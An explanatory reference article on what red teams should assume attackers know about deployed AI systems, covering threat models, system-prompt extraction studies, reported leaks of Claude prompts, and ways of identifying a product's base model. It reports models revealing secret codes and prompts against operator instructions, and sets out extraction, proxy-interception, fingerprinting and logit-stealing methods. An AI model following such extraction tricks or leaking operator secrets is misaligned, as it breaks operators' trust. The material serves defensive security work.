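# What Red Teams Should Assume Attackers Know About Deployed Frontier AI Systems

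## What can an attacker know about a deployed AI system?

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. In AI, the target is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. The red team looks for ways past the safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop users from getting help with harmful acts such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Developers and governments use red-team results to judge the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

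Any red-team test assumes something about what the attacker knows, whether or not the testers write it down. Security engineers record these assumptions in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they have to work with. The description of the attacker's knowledge is often the weakest part. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that papers on both attacks and defences had long neglected what the attacker knows, which made their results hard to compare.

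### The parts of a deployment

As a hypothetical example, a small company sells an AI chemistry tutor to schools. The tutor runs mainly on a base model that the company rents from a frontier developer. The company has also paid to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tutoring conversations. This changes some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

A student's question first goes to an input filter, a separate, smaller classifier that can block it. If the question passes, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the company's written instructions on the tutor's role and limits. An output filter checks the model's answer before the student sees it. Monitoring software and a few staff then search the logs for patterns that no single message would show, and the company closes accounts that break its rules.

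An outsider can learn something about every one of these parts, though by different routes.

| Part | See | Infer | Buy | Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its name, if the company states it | The model family, from the answers | Access to the same model from its developer | The weights |
| Fine-tune | The tutoring manner | Its purpose and rough content | A similar fine-tune of the same base model | The weight changes or the training data |
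| System prompt | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | Its content, from the answers | Nothing | The original text |
| Input filter | Notices that a question was blocked | Which topics and wordings it blocks | The same filter, if it is a commercial product | Its weights and settings |
| Output filter | Answers that vanish or break off | Less than for the input filter | The same filter, if it is a commercial product | Its weights and settings |
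| Monitoring | The published usage rules | Little before a warning arrives | Nothing | The detection rules and logs |
| Account bans | The ban notice | What triggers a ban, at the cost of an account | A fresh account | The internal enforcement rules |

The output filter is harder to study than the input filter because the attacker cannot send it anything directly. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on chains of filters and models, describes the usual situation, in which a query goes through the whole pipeline at once and the attacker reaches the output filter only through what the model writes.

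The tutor also illustrates the distinction that *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws between a model and a system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus an interface, filters and a setting in which people use it, so one model can be part of many systems with different risks. Research on jailbreaks covers some parts of the system much better than others. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into five types: input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, interventions while the model is writing, and output filters. None of the five includes bans or monitoring across many conversations.

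### Knowledge, access and resources

Threat models often conflate an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, access is what they can query or run, and resources are time, money and computing power. Someone who has read the tutor's leaked system prompt still knows what it says after the company closes their account, and someone with five paid accounts can query the tutor extensively without knowing anything about the system behind the chat window.

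Attackers can turn resources into access and access into knowledge, which is probably why the three get mixed up. Money buys accounts, accounts allow queries, and enough queries reveal how a filter behaves. But defenders counter each one differently. Bans and rate limits restrict access, but they do nothing about a system prompt that is already on a public website. Changing the system prompt makes the leaked one out of date, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's budget.

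*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how automated agents extract system prompts, is a good example of separating what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. Its attacker knows only that the target is a language model behind a chat interface. The attacker can send any text and read the reply, repeatedly, within practical limits on rate and cost. This separation makes it easy to see which assumption to change to model a stronger or weaker attacker.

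Proposals for outside evaluators tend to tie knowledge and access together. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) defines three levels, each of which pairs a degree of access to the model with an amount of information, from minimal to comprehensive. This makes sense for evaluators because the developer grants them both under one agreement. Attackers gather information wherever they can, so one with only a free account may still have read the full system prompt.

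### Why "grey-box" is too vague to test against

In the usual terminology, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker has full access to the internals, and a grey-box attacker has some inside knowledge. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines these terms by what the attacker knows and lists the attacker's capabilities, such as sending queries, as a separate dimension. Hurel and colleagues define them by what an evaluator is allowed to access.

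The two outer terms are at least anchored at the ends of a range. Grey-box covers everything between, and authors fill it in as their own problem requires:

- In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, the attacker may know which language model a robot uses and how software calls it, but cannot reach the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters.
- *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) grants much more: the base model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction template, the size of the training set and a sample of similar data. With that much, an attacker could build a fair copy of the chemistry tutor's fine-tune.
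- Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, have in mind people such as compromised insiders with limited authority, who might see logs, documentation or design drawings.
- One of the cases that NIST lists is an attacker who has the model and all its parameters, and lacks only the training data.

The definitions also contradict each other. The robotics survey classes an attacker who knows the model's name as grey-box, while Hurel and colleagues class knowledge of the name as black-box and knowledge of system prompts as grey-box. If the tutor's makers announced that it had withstood grey-box testing, a school could not tell whether the testers had known only the model's name or had its full weights.

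Adding more grey-box categories would not solve this, because attackers' knowledge cannot be ranked on a single scale. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat each piece of information as an oracle, a source that the attacker can consult, and rank one oracle above another if the attacker could compute the second one's output from the first one's in a feasible amount of time. A classifier's weights rank above its scores, and its scores above its final labels, because an attacker can compute the scores from the weights and the labels from the scores. Knowing the network's architecture and being able to query its labels cannot be ranked against each other, because neither provides the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw up separate partial orderings for information about the model, the data, the training and the defences. They also found that attackers who lacked information about the target model could make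 up for much of it with information about its training, and produce attacks almost as potent. That result is for image classifiers and may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to doubt that hiding one part protects a system as much as its owner expects.

The same holds for the tutor. The text of the system prompt and the weights of the input filter are both useful, but neither can be computed from the other. Even if each of the seven parts is simply known or unknown, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible attackers, and 126 of them are grey-box. *STACK* handles the same growth in combinations by fixing two questions: whether the attacker can reach each component separately, and whether access to each is black-box or white-box.

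### A working scale of four levels

No test programme can cover 128 attackers, so the scale below is a simplification. It was created for this reference and is not an established standard. Each level includes the ones before it.

1. The query-only attacker can send inputs and read outputs, and knows nothing else. For the tutor, this is a student with an account.
2. The informed attacker also has what is published, leaked or inferable, such as the system prompt, the identity of the base model and the behaviour of the filters. Getting here takes patience or a web search, and no break-in.
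3. The holder of a stolen part also has a private component, such as a filter's weights, the fine-tune or the source code.
4. The full-access attacker has the weights and design of the whole deployment.

The scale ranks things that have no natural order, which is a problem especially at level three. A stolen input filter and a stolen fine-tune help an attacker in different ways, so a test at that level still has to specify which part was stolen. A stolen part also gives the attacker access as well as knowledge, since they can run the filter on their own hardware as often as they like, without being monitored or risking an account ban. The scale also leaves out resources. A query-only attacker with a year and a large budget may well do more damage than a better-informed one with an afternoon, so a threat model has to specify the attacker's resources separately.

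### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers long ago settled on an answer to the question of what to assume an opponent knows, and security researchers now cite it in arguments about AI. It comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, set six conditions for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that the sender and receiver must be able to remember the key, a small piece of information they share, without written notes and change it whenever they like.

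His reasons were practical. When he said that a system must not need secrecy, he meant secrecy about its material part (the tables, code books and machines), not about the key. An army has to give these materials to many people, and any engagement involving one of those people can compromise the whole system, even if nobody is disloyal. He condemned the code dictionary the French army then used for this reason alone. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

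The modern version is stricter. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* states that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should assume everything else, including the algorithm, is public knowledge. The rule does not oblige anyone to publish a design.

Kerckhoffs also answered some officers who thought a weak cipher was good enough, because wartime orders stop mattering within hours and the key can always be changed. An AI company that plans to patch each jailbreak as it appears is making roughly the same argument. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can read every other message sent under the same key. He thought it was essential to be able to change keys, but a mistake to rely on doing so through a long campaign.

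Applying the principle to the chemistry tutor requires identifying its key. A key in Kerckhoffs's sense is small, few people hold it, and its owner can replace it at will, which makes the old one useless to a thief. The system prompt is small and easy to replace, but the model receives it in every conversation, including those with attackers. The weights of the base model are secret and enormous, and replacing them means training another model. Cryptographers can often prove what an opponent without the key cannot do, but NIST points out that no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences are trusted because they worked in tests. It is not yet clear whether any part of a deployment can serve as a key.

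### What one current benchmark assumes

Current evaluations do not agree on how much the attacker knows. A clear recent example of a low assumption comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent each request once as it stood and again in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and compared the share of safe responses. The difference is what they call the resilience gap:

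resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

Across all models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The attacker behind these figures submits only one prompt and reads one response. This attacker has no access to the weights, training data, system prompt, filter details or hidden configuration, and the threat model excludes attempts to extract the system prompt. Even the query-only attacker can do more, because they can read a refusal and try again. Other authors also use "black-box" to describe a more capable attacker. Xu and colleagues' black-box attacker, for example, adapts prompts over many attempts and may practise on a surrogate, a similar model under the attacker's control.

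The choice makes sense partly because a benchmark that needs only a prompt and a response can test a bare model and a complete product with filters in the same way. Maple and colleagues also present these limits as the scope of a first full release, which they plan to widen later. Still, all eight tested models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so a real attacker could know far more about them than the benchmark allows. A user who can try several techniques on the same request needs only one to work, so 18.65% is a poor guide to how often a persistent user would succeed.

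*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, assumes an attacker who knows the design of the defence and has ample computing power, in order to test whether the defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. The same chemistry tutor could do well on the earlier kind of test and fail this one.

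## How much of the system prompt should be assumed known?

A red team should assume that attackers have the whole system prompt of a widely used product, and that anyone who wants the prompt of a small one, like the chemistry tutor, can get most of it. Outsiders have been extracting system prompts since at least 2023, and in autumn 2026 they were posting those of new frontier models within hours of release.

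System prompts leak because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Labels mark where each piece came from, but nothing in the model's design keeps the pieces apart. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's when the two conflict. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) stresses that a model has to learn this ranking and can get it wrong. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is part of the same stream, so it works only as long as the model follows it.

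### The record of leaks

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list several early cases. In 2023 researchers attacked 36 commercial applications built on language models and found 31 vulnerable, and some of the attacks stole prompts. Ten vendors confirmed the flaws. A later study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are chatbots people configure on top of OpenAI's ChatGPT, found 92.2% vulnerable to prompt extraction. Since 2025, public archives on GitHub have collected the prompts of coding assistants such as Cursor and Replit, along with those of more than 30 other products.

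The best-documented prompt leaks of 2026 involve Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, described a leaked prompt of 1,585 lines, much of it about using tools. Claude Opus 5 followed on July 24. Secondhand accounts put its leaked prompt at either about 135,000 or about 200,000 characters.

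Within hours of Fable 5.1's release on September 1, a well-known hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted a prompt of more than 275,000 characters, according to *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The version Anthropic published had about 27,000 characters. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, and 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported that its prompt leaked a little over two hours later.

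| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | June 9 | September 1 | November 9 |
| Leak | Soon after release | Within hours | After about two hours |
| Characters in the leaked text | About 120,000 | Over 275,000 | 953,659 |
| Built-in tools in the leaked text | 18 | 46 | 128 |

With a product this popular, it hardly matters how difficult extraction is for any one person, because one success is enough for everybody. If *n* people try and each has an independent chance *p* of getting the prompt, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

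1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 people each have a 1% chance of extracting the prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people copy each other's methods, but the conclusion holds even with substantial correlation. Everyone else can then read the prompt on GitHub. Fewer people try to extract the tutor's prompt, so it may never appear in an archive. That protects it from casual attackers but not from someone who targets it specifically.

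A leaked prompt also stays current for a long time. Anthropic sometimes used to revise the prompt of a model already in service. Its public archive, *System Prompts*, has three dated versions for Claude Opus 4 but only one for each model from the 4.6 generation onward. Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model for 69 days. Even if its prompt had taken six hours to leak, it would have been secret for less than half a percent of that time.

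### The leaked and published texts of Fable 5.2

Anthropic published a prompt of 31,881 characters for Fable 5.2, which is 3.3% of the 953,659 in the leaked text. 凤凰网 concluded that the company was hiding nearly everything. The character counts are easy to check because the leaked file is public, but the two texts aren't directly comparable.

The same article lists about 196,000 characters of rules on behaviour, memory and safety, about 330,000 of tool definitions, and about 428,000 in 44 "skills", which are manuals for tasks such as making a spreadsheet or booking a restaurant table by phone. Tools and skills account for roughly four-fifths of the difference. If the published text lies within the behavioural rules, as seems likely, Anthropic published about 16% of them, which is still a small share but five times the headline figure.

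Claude also probably doesn't receive all 953,659 characters in an ordinary conversation. At roughly four characters per token (the unit in which models process text and developers charge for it), the file comes to about 240,000 tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so sending the file once would cost nearly $2 before any discount for reused text. Anthropic already had a way to avoid this. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes instructions for Claude to search for tools that were available but not yet loaded. The leaked file may well contain everything Claude can load, and no single session would need all of it.

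The leaked text and Anthropic's published prompts may come from different products. 凤凰网 reported that Pliny got the leaked text by breaking into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, while the published prompts cover the claude.ai website and the mobile apps. If the leaked text is Claude Code's prompt, the 3.3% means very little.

Its size is evidence against that, though. *Just Ask* extracted Claude Code's main prompt when the tool was running on an earlier model, and that prompt had 6,973 tokens, or very roughly 28,000 characters. The behavioural part of the Fable 5.2 text alone is seven times as long. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company has since shortened the prompt and found that its newer models work better with less instruction. The Fable 5.2 text also includes procedures for filing expense claims, refilling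 prescriptions and importing memories from other AI assistants, which don't look like the contents of a programming tool's prompt.

The leaked text more likely came from the general Claude app. Willison noted that in September 2026 Anthropic began to merge its chat product with Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work for the user. The text would suit that combined product well, and Pliny may have used Claude Code to extract it. This is an inference from the text's size and content, and Anthropic could confirm or refute it by publishing the rest.

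### How to tell whether an extracted prompt is real

A language model can invent a convincing system prompt, so an extracted prompt needs to be checked. The simplest check is to repeat the extraction. Invented details tend to change between attempts, while text the model is actually reading stays the same. Getting the same text from quite different requests is better evidence, because the wording of one request is then less likely to have suggested the answer.

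Agreement can still mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. All 41 models in *Just Ask* passed the study's consistency test, yet 11 of them (26.8%) named the wrong developer as their own. A denial is also weak evidence. 凤凰网 reported that Pliny put a remark about liking turtles into a hidden label attached to his message. Claude replied twice that the message was blank, but when he asked it to guess his favourite animal, it answered "turtle".

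Facts that the model could not have learned in training are stronger evidence that it is reciting its system prompt. A passage from the Opus 5 prompt quoted by Willison (2026) says that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. It also says that both events came after the end of Claude's training data. If a model without web access recites those dates, it must have got them from the conversation, most likely from the system prompt.

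A system prompt published by the developer settles whether the matching parts of a leak are real. The leaked Fable 5.1 text contained a ban on reproducing song lyrics, with an exception for works from before 1929, and a specific ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes matching passages from Anthropic's official version. The match is good evidence for the overlapping part of the leak but weak evidence for the other nine-tenths, because a forger could copy the official text and make up the rest.

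Testers can check leaked text from the unpublished parts by seeing whether the model behaves as the text describes. The official prompt includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request, it offered the axolotl in almost the same words. A tester could do this with any leaked passage that describes unusual enough behavior.

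Sometimes an attacker may not need to question the model, because the original prompt is on the user's own computer. Claude Code is a program that people install, and an outside group had recovered its prompts by taking the installation package apart. *Just Ask* compared one of these, the prompt for a helper that explores files for the main agent, with its own extraction of the same prompt. The two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 would be identical. The wording differed in places, so an extraction can be right about the rules without being a verbatim copy. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that Anthropic also published Claude Code's source code by mistake in March 2026.

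Two genuine extractions from one model can differ. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it described a core prompt followed by blocks for the features switched on in that session, such as memory, web search or file creation. That could explain the two lengths for Opus 5, since one person might have used the website with few features on and another a desktop app with many. The shorter text might also be an extraction that stopped early. Length alone cannot show which happened, and the shorter text would be genuine in either case.

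### Two studies of extraction

*Just Ask* first appeared in January 2026. An automated agent tried to recover the system prompts of 41 commercial models, of which 12 were closed models from developers such as OpenAI and Google, 23 were open models and 6 were community fine-tunes. It had 20 attempts at each. The researchers did not know the true prompts, so they measured success by agreement. They converted each recovered text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the texts were when the agent repeated one approach and when it switched approaches. The score is the average of the two:

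consistency = (agreement within an approach + agreement across approaches) / 2

An extraction counted as successful if it scored at least 0.7, and extraction succeeded on all 41 models. It took an average of 4.8 conversation turns on closed models and 1.3 on the fine-tunes, so commercial developers' safety training seems to slow extraction.

The 100% figure is weaker than it sounds because the score is an average, so an extraction with 0.9 agreement within an approach and only 0.5 across approaches would pass. A more serious problem is that the agent reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' APIs. A model served that way may have no hidden prompt. Anthropic, for one, does not apply its app prompts to its API. A model without a system prompt can still consistently describe the principles its developer trained into it. That might be why 96%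 of the recovered texts contained a general commitment to being harmless, 91% to being helpful and 89% to being honest. The study establishes only that 41 models gave a stable account of their instructions, and some of them may have had no system prompt to leak.

The study's controlled experiment is more reliable because the researchers knew the real prompts. They ran four frontier models under three defence settings and compared what the agent recovered with the original. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt lowered extraction quality by 6.0%. Adding a description of known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%. Operators may as well use the stronger defence, but an attacker whose copy is about four-fifths as faithful still knows most of what the prompt contains.

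Nevan, a study published by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues in November 2026, used a much stricter definition of success. The researchers gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. Software hid the code from the agent, and only an exact match counted as success. The codes used upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, which allow 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, combinations, so a model had practically no chance of producing the right one by luck.

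The study covered 363 models, compared with two to ten in earlier studies of this type. It obtained the code from 296, or 82%. The remaining 67 did not pass the test, however. Fifty were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so 82% is better read as a minimum for this collection of models. But the study counted a model after a single disclosure, and did not measure how often each model would disclose the code on a typical attempt.

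Zoppi Serpa and colleagues take a capture to mean only that the model put a user's request above its system instruction at least once. A model might guard a password or a patient's record differently from a meaningless code. A model that gives up a code may also still refuse to help with a weapon, so the 82% shouldn't go into a risk estimate as a jailbreak rate.

Neither study checked a complete prompt extracted from a real product word for word against the original, though a complete prompt is what an attacker would most want. The comparison with Claude Code's installation package comes closest, but it covers only one prompt. The leaks are better evidence on this point than the experiments, though they weren't designed as research.

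### What developers publish themselves

Some of the text in these leaks was never secret. Anthropic publishes dated copies of the core prompts for its website and mobile apps, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He has also turned the archive into a public history that shows what changed from one model to the next.

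The archive has gaps that matter to a red team. It omits Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts on a user's files and accounts. It also omits the tool descriptions, which Willison got for Opus 4.7 by asking the model, which listed 23 tools without resistance. Anthropic doesn't seem to have tried to hide them, so "leak" may be too strong a word for some of this information.

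The published text can even be misleading. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such passage, so a reader would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rule. When Willison asked the model, its reply detailed when it may end a conversation and attributed the rules to one of the unpublished blocks. A tester who relied only on the published text would have missed an active feature.

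### What a prompt reveals

The tool definitions are probably the part of the system prompt most useful to an attacker, because they describe what the model can do outside the conversation and what inputs each action takes. In the leaked Fable 5.2 text, the definition of a single tool for displaying web applications was 37,794 characters long.

A prompt also contains policies and their exceptions. For illegal drugs, the published Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to give overdose signs and dangerous interactions but no doses or production methods. *Just Ask* argues that this kind of detail helps attackers, because someone who knows when a model answers more freely can try to make a request appear to meet those conditions.

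Some rules lose little effectiveness when exposed because software enforces them. According to 凤凰网, when Fable 5.2 works on a user's computer, commands that delete files fail by default until the user approves them. An attacker who reads about this restriction still has to get past it. If a rule depends only on the model's compliance, as may be true of the same text's ban on making bank transfers, an attacker who reads it learns which behaviour to target.

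Prompts can also reveal facts about the company and its training methods. In the leaked Fable 5.2 prompt, Anthropic reportedly tells Claude that training has reduced its skill at optimising low-level code for AI chips, and that it should doubt its own judgement in that area. The new rules on song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the Fable 5 and 5.1 prompts and finds that Anthropic relaxed its rules on bullet points. Breunig reads such changes as a record of each model's quirks and of the company's design decisions.

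A system prompt may also disclose that a product has filters or that it passes risky requests to another model. For Fable 5, both facts were already public at the time of launch. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that classifiers check incoming requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the system can refuse a flagged request or hand it to the less capable Opus 4.8. Users see a notice when that happens.

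The system prompt does not contain the filters themselves. They work whether or not the model has any information about them, so operators have no reason to include the filters' weights, their blocking thresholds, or the rules monitoring staff use to flag accounts. The Fable 5.2 leak was long, but its reported contents include none of these. In the tutor's case, a leaked prompt would show that the tutor must not discuss making explosives, but not which wordings the input filter catches or how many questions must be blocked before someone looks at the logs.

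### Giving testers the prompt

The red team should get the full prompt on the first day. The operator already has it, so sharing it takes almost no effort, and testers who have to extract it first will spend paid time on something that real attackers may be able to download. The full prompt is everything the model receives, including tool definitions, feature blocks and any skills it can load. Since software assembles this text separately for each session, the safest source is a dated log from every version of the product under test. Testers who receive only the core text of a product like Fable 5.2 would know less about its prompt than the public can find online.

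When a test starts with the system prompt known, extracting the prompt no longer counts as a finding, unless the operator was relying on its secrecy. The test should instead look for safeguards that fail once the attacker has read the prompt. The operator should move any such safeguard out of the prompt and into software that checks the model's actions or outputs, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend for any critical behaviour.

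Operators should treat any secret in the system prompt as already public. The security organisation OWASP, whose guidance Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite, warns against keeping passwords, access keys and database connection details there. An operator who finds one should replace it as well as remove it, because they can't know who has read it. The same applies to less obvious secrets. If the tutor's makers have put the answers to next month's exam in its prompt so that it can mark practice papers, they should assume that the students have them.

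## Can an attacker find out which model a product is built on?

An attacker can usually find out which model a product is built on. Many companies name the base model themselves. When a company doesn't, an outsider can often identify the model by asking it a few dozen one-word questions, which costs a few cents. The name is much more useful to an attacker if the base model has open weights than if it is closed, because the attacker can then download a close relative of the product and study it in full.

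### Announcements and slips

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. 凤凰网 reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share a model. Attackers therefore know that the public product has the restricted model's abilities behind its safeguards, and that a jailbreak could unlock them.

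In March 2026, Cursor, the maker of a popular coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn routed the program's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which showed both the base model and part of the training method. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

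Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon patched Composer 2 to block it too, but the name was already public. It also stayed useful for a long time, since Composer 2.5, which followed in May, used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but changing its base model means repeating most of its own training.

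### Identifying a model from its answers

If no announcement or slip reveals the model, an attacker can still use its habits to help identify it. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

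Identification is then a statistical test. The tester puts the same questions to many known models, records how often each gives each answer, puts the questions to the unknown product, and picks the model most likely to have produced its answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did this with 94 current models and 96 questions such as "Name a smell", each asked eight times. Every candidate model gets a score, summed over all the product's answers:

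score = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)]

Here *n* is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to that question, *N* is the number of times the tester asked it, and *V* is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, model B never did, and *V* is 10. If the product answers "petrichor" once, that adds log(6.1/9) to A's score and log(0.1/9) to B's, which makes A 61 times as likely as B. The added 0.1 prevents one odd answer from ruling a model out.

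| Questions, each asked once | Exact model identified | Right family identified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

A random guess would identify the exact model 1.1% of the time. Parikh also tested the method blind on ten models served by a different host, and it identified all ten with the full set of questions.

Older methods were more elaborate. LLMmap, from 2025, told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, but it needed a trained classifier and eight crafted queries that a provider could learn to recognise. Model Equality Testing, also from 2025, tests only whether an endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as those of a reference copy. It found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models did not match the weights Meta released. Both sets of figures come from Parikh's summary of the earlier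 work.

Parikh's own audit covered 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The last was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its responses resembled those of Google's Gemma 4 and usually gave that name when Parikh asked for the model's name. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release. A company that rented this endpoint would have been wrong about which model its product was built on, so a red team should check which model users actually reach.

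### Harder cases: system prompts, fine-tunes and disguises

The chemistry tutor would be harder to identify than a bare endpoint, partly because of its system prompt. In Parikh's tests, a one-line prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but asking more questions recovered most of the loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, 91% to 94% of identifications were correct. A real product's prompt is much longer than one line, and the tutor's would probably tell it to refuse off-topic questions, such as those about villains and desserts. But an attacker could ask only chemistry questions, such as "Name an element", which is already among Parikh's 96 questions.

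The fine-tune is a bigger obstacle. Parikh's method chooses among models that the tester has already sampled, and nobody outside the company has sampled the tutor's private version, so the attacker has to recognise it by its resemblance to another model. Bruckner's test of family resemblance is closer to this situation. It matched each of 163 models to the nearest other model, and the two belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. An attacker would probably do better than that with a lightly fine-tuned product, because they can sample the base model itself and not just other models in its family.

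The evidence on individual fine-tunes is mixed:

- Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could tell apart even different LoRA versions of one base model. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on.
- Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model in Bruckner's data as two samples from a single model typically are. Parikh found the same pairing with different questions. Writer has not named a base for it, and similar answers don't prove descent.
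- One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found its answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Heavy further training can evidently erase the resemblance.

Hiding a product's base model is easier than passing off one model as another, because the company only has to make its product look less like the original, while a host has to imitate a particular model on any question a customer might ask. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) tested having a second model reword every answer. It measured how much meaning survived as well as how often LLMmap failed, since a rewrite that changed everything would defeat identification but ruin the product. Modarres and colleagues found that paraphrasing and removing surface cues weakened identification but left a substantial signal. For the tutor, a second model call on every answer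 seems an expensive way to hide a name that a single identifier left exposed by mistake could reveal.

### What the interface gives away

Billing records helped settle the Maverick case. Different models divide the same text into tokens differently, so the number of tokens billed can identify a model. Parikh sent three messages to the suspect endpoint and was billed for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as for Gemma 4 elsewhere. The counts for the real Maverick are 15, 40 and 21. Bills can also reveal hidden text in the input. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Students using the tutor never see these bills, so only people who buy access to the model directly can use this method.

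Some interfaces have returned numbers that reveal part of a model's architecture. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, where *d* is the model's width, by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only *d* independent directions because they all come from the same *d* numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can find *d* by counting those directions.

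Carlini and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The final matrix is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy, but knowing the width can rule out many candidates for the base model.

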